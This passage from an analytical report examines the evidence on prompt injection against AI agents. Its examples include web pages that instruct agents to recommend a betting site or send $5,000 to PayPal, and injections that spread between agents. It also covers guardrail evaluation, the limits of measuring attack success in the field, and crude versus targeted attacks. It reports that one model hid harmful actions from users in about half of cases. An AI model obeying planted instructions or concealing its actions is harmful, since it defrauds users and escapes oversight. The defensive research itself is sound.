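The creator of the scam page that Unit 42 found apparently wanted to make money from it. Unit 42's other cases include a page that imitates a betting company and contains instructions for AI systems to recommend it, and two sites with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. These cases are better evidence of intent than a researcher's demonstration, but weaker evidence of success. EchoLeak worked, though apparently nobody used it against a victim. The scam page was aimed at real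 systems, but it may never have fooled one. None of the web surveys documents a criminal theft through an injected agent, which would show both intent and success. However, the surveys looked for planted text rather than victims, so they would probably have missed such a theft.

### Spread from one agent to another

In multi-agent systems, an attack could copy itself as a computer worm does. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had produced prompt injections that do this. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the malicious text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. This happened in simulated environments, and OpenAI observed no effects outside them. The company plans to train future models to resist such copying.

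There seems to be no well-documented case of an injection spreading between agents in real use. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the messages would pass through private systems whose owners may not notice or report the spread.

An attack could spread even if each agent rarely obeyed it. Suppose every agent that an attacker takes over sends the text to n other agents, and each of them obeys and passes it on with probability q. Then

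new agents taken over by each compromised agent = n × q, on average.

Suppose a corrupted agent has a 0.5% chance (q) of corrupting each agent it reaches. If it reaches 100 others, it corrupts 0.5 of them on average, and the attack dies out. At 300, the average rises to 1.5 and the attack can grow. The usual multi-agent benchmark can't measure this spread because it fixes the number of corrupted agents before the run. To estimate how many others an agent reaches (n), an operator would need to know which agents read whose messages in the real system.

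### What operators publish about their defenses

Operators could answer many of these questions, because they have the traffic data. In October 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber published one of the more detailed accounts of a guardrail in production, *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system that checks each message to a customer-facing agent, and each reply, against descriptions of what that agent is supposed to do. For example, a ride-booking assistant should refuse to give medical advice, even if the question is harmless.

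On Pal and colleagues' own benchmark, the guardrail wrongly approved 4.7% of the messages it should have stopped, compared with 25.0% for a general-purpose language model in the same role. Overall accuracy rose from 85.7% to 95.9%. In their summary, they describe the rates of wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed messages under production workloads only as "very low". The 4.7% can't be used as a field rate because it comes from a benchmark.

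The threat model also differs from that of most indirect injection tests. The attacker is a user who types into the agent's public interface and has no access to the agent's documents, tools or memory. Pal and colleagues explicitly exclude indirect prompt injection. Their guardrail might still block a bad final reply caused by an injection, but it doesn't inspect the agent's intermediate actions. If hidden text made an agent issue a refund and then give a normal answer, the guardrail would miss the refund.

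The paper does describe a useful way to collect field evidence. Before the guardrail starts blocking anything, it runs in shadow mode, where it classifies real traffic but its decisions have no effect. Uber uses this to find legitimate requests that its descriptions had missed. An operator could also compare several guardrails in shadow mode on the same traffic, which would remove the difference between benchmark messages and real ones. But attackers don't react to a guardrail that never blocks them, so a shadow test is still static and measures performance only against the attacks people already send.

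Reviewers also have to decide which messages were attacks. They can read a sample of the blocked messages to find the harmless ones. Finding attacks among the allowed messages is much harder because there may be very few. If reviewers read 3,000 allowed messages and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% are attacks. A service that handles a million messages a day could still be letting through nearly a thousand attacks each day.

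### Why the field rate is hard to know

Calculating a field rate takes the number of successful attacks and the number of attempts, and operators usually know neither. Suppose a company's logs show 1,000 blocked attacks and 2 successful thefts:

| Invented example | Successes | Attempts | Field rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company recorded | 2 | 1,002 | 0.2% |
| It noticed only a tenth of the thefts | 20 | 1,020 | 2.0% |
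| It also missed 9,000 failed attempts | 20 | 10,020 | 0.2% |

The first error makes the defense look ten times better than it is, and the second makes it look worse. In this example the errors happen to cancel out, so the recorded rate is right even though both numbers it is based on are wrong. In practice, nobody would know whether the errors had canceled out.

Some successful attacks likely go undetected, because a good attack is hard to notice. In Gray Swan's Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the harmful action from the user in about half the cases where it took one. Some harms would also be hard to trace to an injection. If an agent recommends a worse hotel because of hidden text on the hotel's website, the customer may think the agent just made a poor choice. Failed attempts are easy to miss too, since an agent that ignores a malicious line in a web page may leave no sign that the line was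 there.

Attackers also choose their targets, so comparing companies' attack records can be misleading. Suppose one bank installs a strong guardrail and another a weak one. If criminals learn about the difference and move to the second bank, the first may record few successful attacks partly because few skilled attackers still target it. A strong defense may also have a worse record than a weak one because the agent it protects controls more money and attracts better attackers.

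An operator could reduce this problem by randomly assigning one of two guardrails to each user of the same product. Attackers who couldn't tell which users had which guardrail would face both equally often. The operator would still have to find the successful attacks, and would need a lot of traffic if they were rare. It might also be reluctant to leave half of its users with the guardrail it thinks is worse, or to publish the result.

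### Crude attacks and targeted ones

The injections found on the web resemble those in a static benchmark because people copy them from templates, leave them in place for months and don't adjust them to a particular agent. A static test may therefore be a reasonable guide for an operator worried mainly about such injections. The results are also similar. The closed models complied in 0.6% of the summary runs, and Chang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 of the fixed AgentDojo attacks they tried.

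However, the attacks resemble each other mostly in how people produce them. Their aims differ, and AgentDojo's standard template addresses the user and the model by name, which a site owner writing for every crawler that visits can't do. Sampling from the web collection, with each template weighted by how often agents encounter it, could make a benchmark of crude attacks more realistic. The benchmark would then contain many more requests for random numbers and far fewer for bank transfers.

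Targeted attacks are closer to the adaptive tests. Someone who wants to steal from a particular company can find out which assistant it uses, practice on a copy and send only the version that works. The people who discovered EchoLeak worked more like this than like the site owners in the web surveys. Targeted attacks are the kind these surveys are least likely to find, so finding few of them is weak evidence that they are rare.

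The two kinds of attack can also affect the success rate and the losses very differently:

| Invented example | Crude attacks | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 10 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Successes | 100 | 5 |
| Loss per success | $10 | $100,000 |
| Total loss | $1,000 | $500,000 |

The overall success rate is about 0.1%, almost the same as the rate for crude attacks, so a static benchmark could predict it well. But targeted attacks cause more than 99% of the losses. A guardrail that stopped every crude attack and no targeted ones would cut the number of successful attacks by 95% but save the company only $1,000.

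The division between crude and targeted attacks may not last. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the low compliance they measured partly to most prompts being static, and they expect more adaptive prompts as website owners get better at identifying which agent is visiting. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because attackers are using agents to automate their work. Nasr and colleagues found that adapting an attack already takes few resources in the laboratory. If criminals can automate this adaptation for each product they target, mass attacks will start to resemble the adaptive tests too.
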